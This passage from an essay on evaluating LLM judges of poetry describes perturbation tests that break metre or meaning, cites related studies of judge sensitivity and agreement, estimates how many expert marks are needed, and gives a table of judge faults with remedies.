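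No published study seems to have run this full test on poems and compared the results with experts' marks. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, did something similar with prose. Moëll damaged five famous passages in several ways and had DeepSeek R1 score each version in five separate runs. These are the average drops on a ten-point scale:

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
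| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Rhythm flattened into uniform short sentences | 1.99 |
| Author's voice made generic | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 |
| All five | 5.64 |

Flattening the rhythm of prose lowered the judge's score by 5.4 points for F. Scott Fitzgerald but only 0.2 for Toni Morrison. Flattening the rhythm also changes the sentence structure, so the two effects are hard to separate, and neither is an effect of metre.

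Without human scores, we can't tell whether these drops are too large or too small. The drop for vocabulary may be small because swapping a few words did less damage than rewriting whole sentences. Measuring how far experts' scores drop after the same changes would settle that. The combined drop is also smaller than the sum of the separate drops, 8.1 points, probably because the scores were approaching the bottom of the scale. A four-version test would have the same problem if the wrong meaning alone earned the lowest mark.

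An older test shows a pattern more like Judge A's. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors in good answers and counted an error as detected if the judge's score fell. In long-form answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 83 of 91 coherence errors but only 18 of 100 spelling errors. It may have recognised more of the spelling errors but treated them as too minor to lower the score.

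*AutoMetrics* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model damage a text while preserving one named quality. A researcher could adapt it to make the altered poems, preserving either meaning or metre. People who can scan verse should check the results, because a model that can't detect metre can't reliably preserve it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) also found that when a model checks minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in one respect, like the versions here, the resulting benchmark is easier for language models.

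### How many expert marks the test needs

Comparing versions of the same poem removes many of the differences between poems, so this test needs fewer poems than a correlation does. Suppose the gap between the experts' drop for metre and the judge's varies from poem to poem with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% margin of error for the average gap over n poems is about 1.96 × 2/√n, which is 1 point for 16 poems and 0.5 for 62. Sixteen poems would be enough to detect the error in Judge A, whose drop is 2.5 points too small. Detecting a gap of half a point would take well over 62 poems.

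Each version needs marks from several experts, and no expert should see two versions of the same poem, since the comparison would reveal what had changed. Twelve experts could each mark one version of each of the 16 poems, four poems of each type. If the organisers rotate the versions among the experts, each version gets three marks, 192 in total.

Hernandez and colleagues checked their poetry judge against one person's marks for 30 poems. The correlation was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87.

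*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a formal standard for replacing human raters: a judge should agree with a panel at least as well as one of its members does. A judge can apparently meet this standard by giving marks that cluster closely together. When judging the consistency of 1,600 news summaries, Mistral passed against all three human annotators, although its marks had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. GPT-4o passed against none of them, despite a correlation of 0.62.

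The likely reason is that people gave most summaries the top mark and Mistral did too. A judge that approved every poem's metre could pass the same way if most of the poems scanned, but it would fail the four-version test, where half of them don't scan.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The four versions can also help identify why a judge goes wrong. This requires the judge to give a separate score for metre as well as an overall one, and to scan the lines in another prompt.

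| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall for broken metre only after the rubric mentions it | The prompt left metre out | Name the form and state its rules |
| The judge's scansion misses the planted faults | It can't detect them | Use a form checker |
| The scansion finds the faults but the scores barely fall | It gives them too little weight | Convert the number of faults into a mark by a fixed rule |
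| The metre mark falls when only the meaning is wrong | Halo effect | Use a separate prompt for metre, or a form checker if that fails |
| All scores are too high but the drops are right | A constant shift | Subtract the average excess |
| Both drops are too small by the same factor | Compression | Rank the poems in small batches |

A judge can have several of these faults at once, so fixing one may expose another. After each change, the researcher should repeat the test on new poems.
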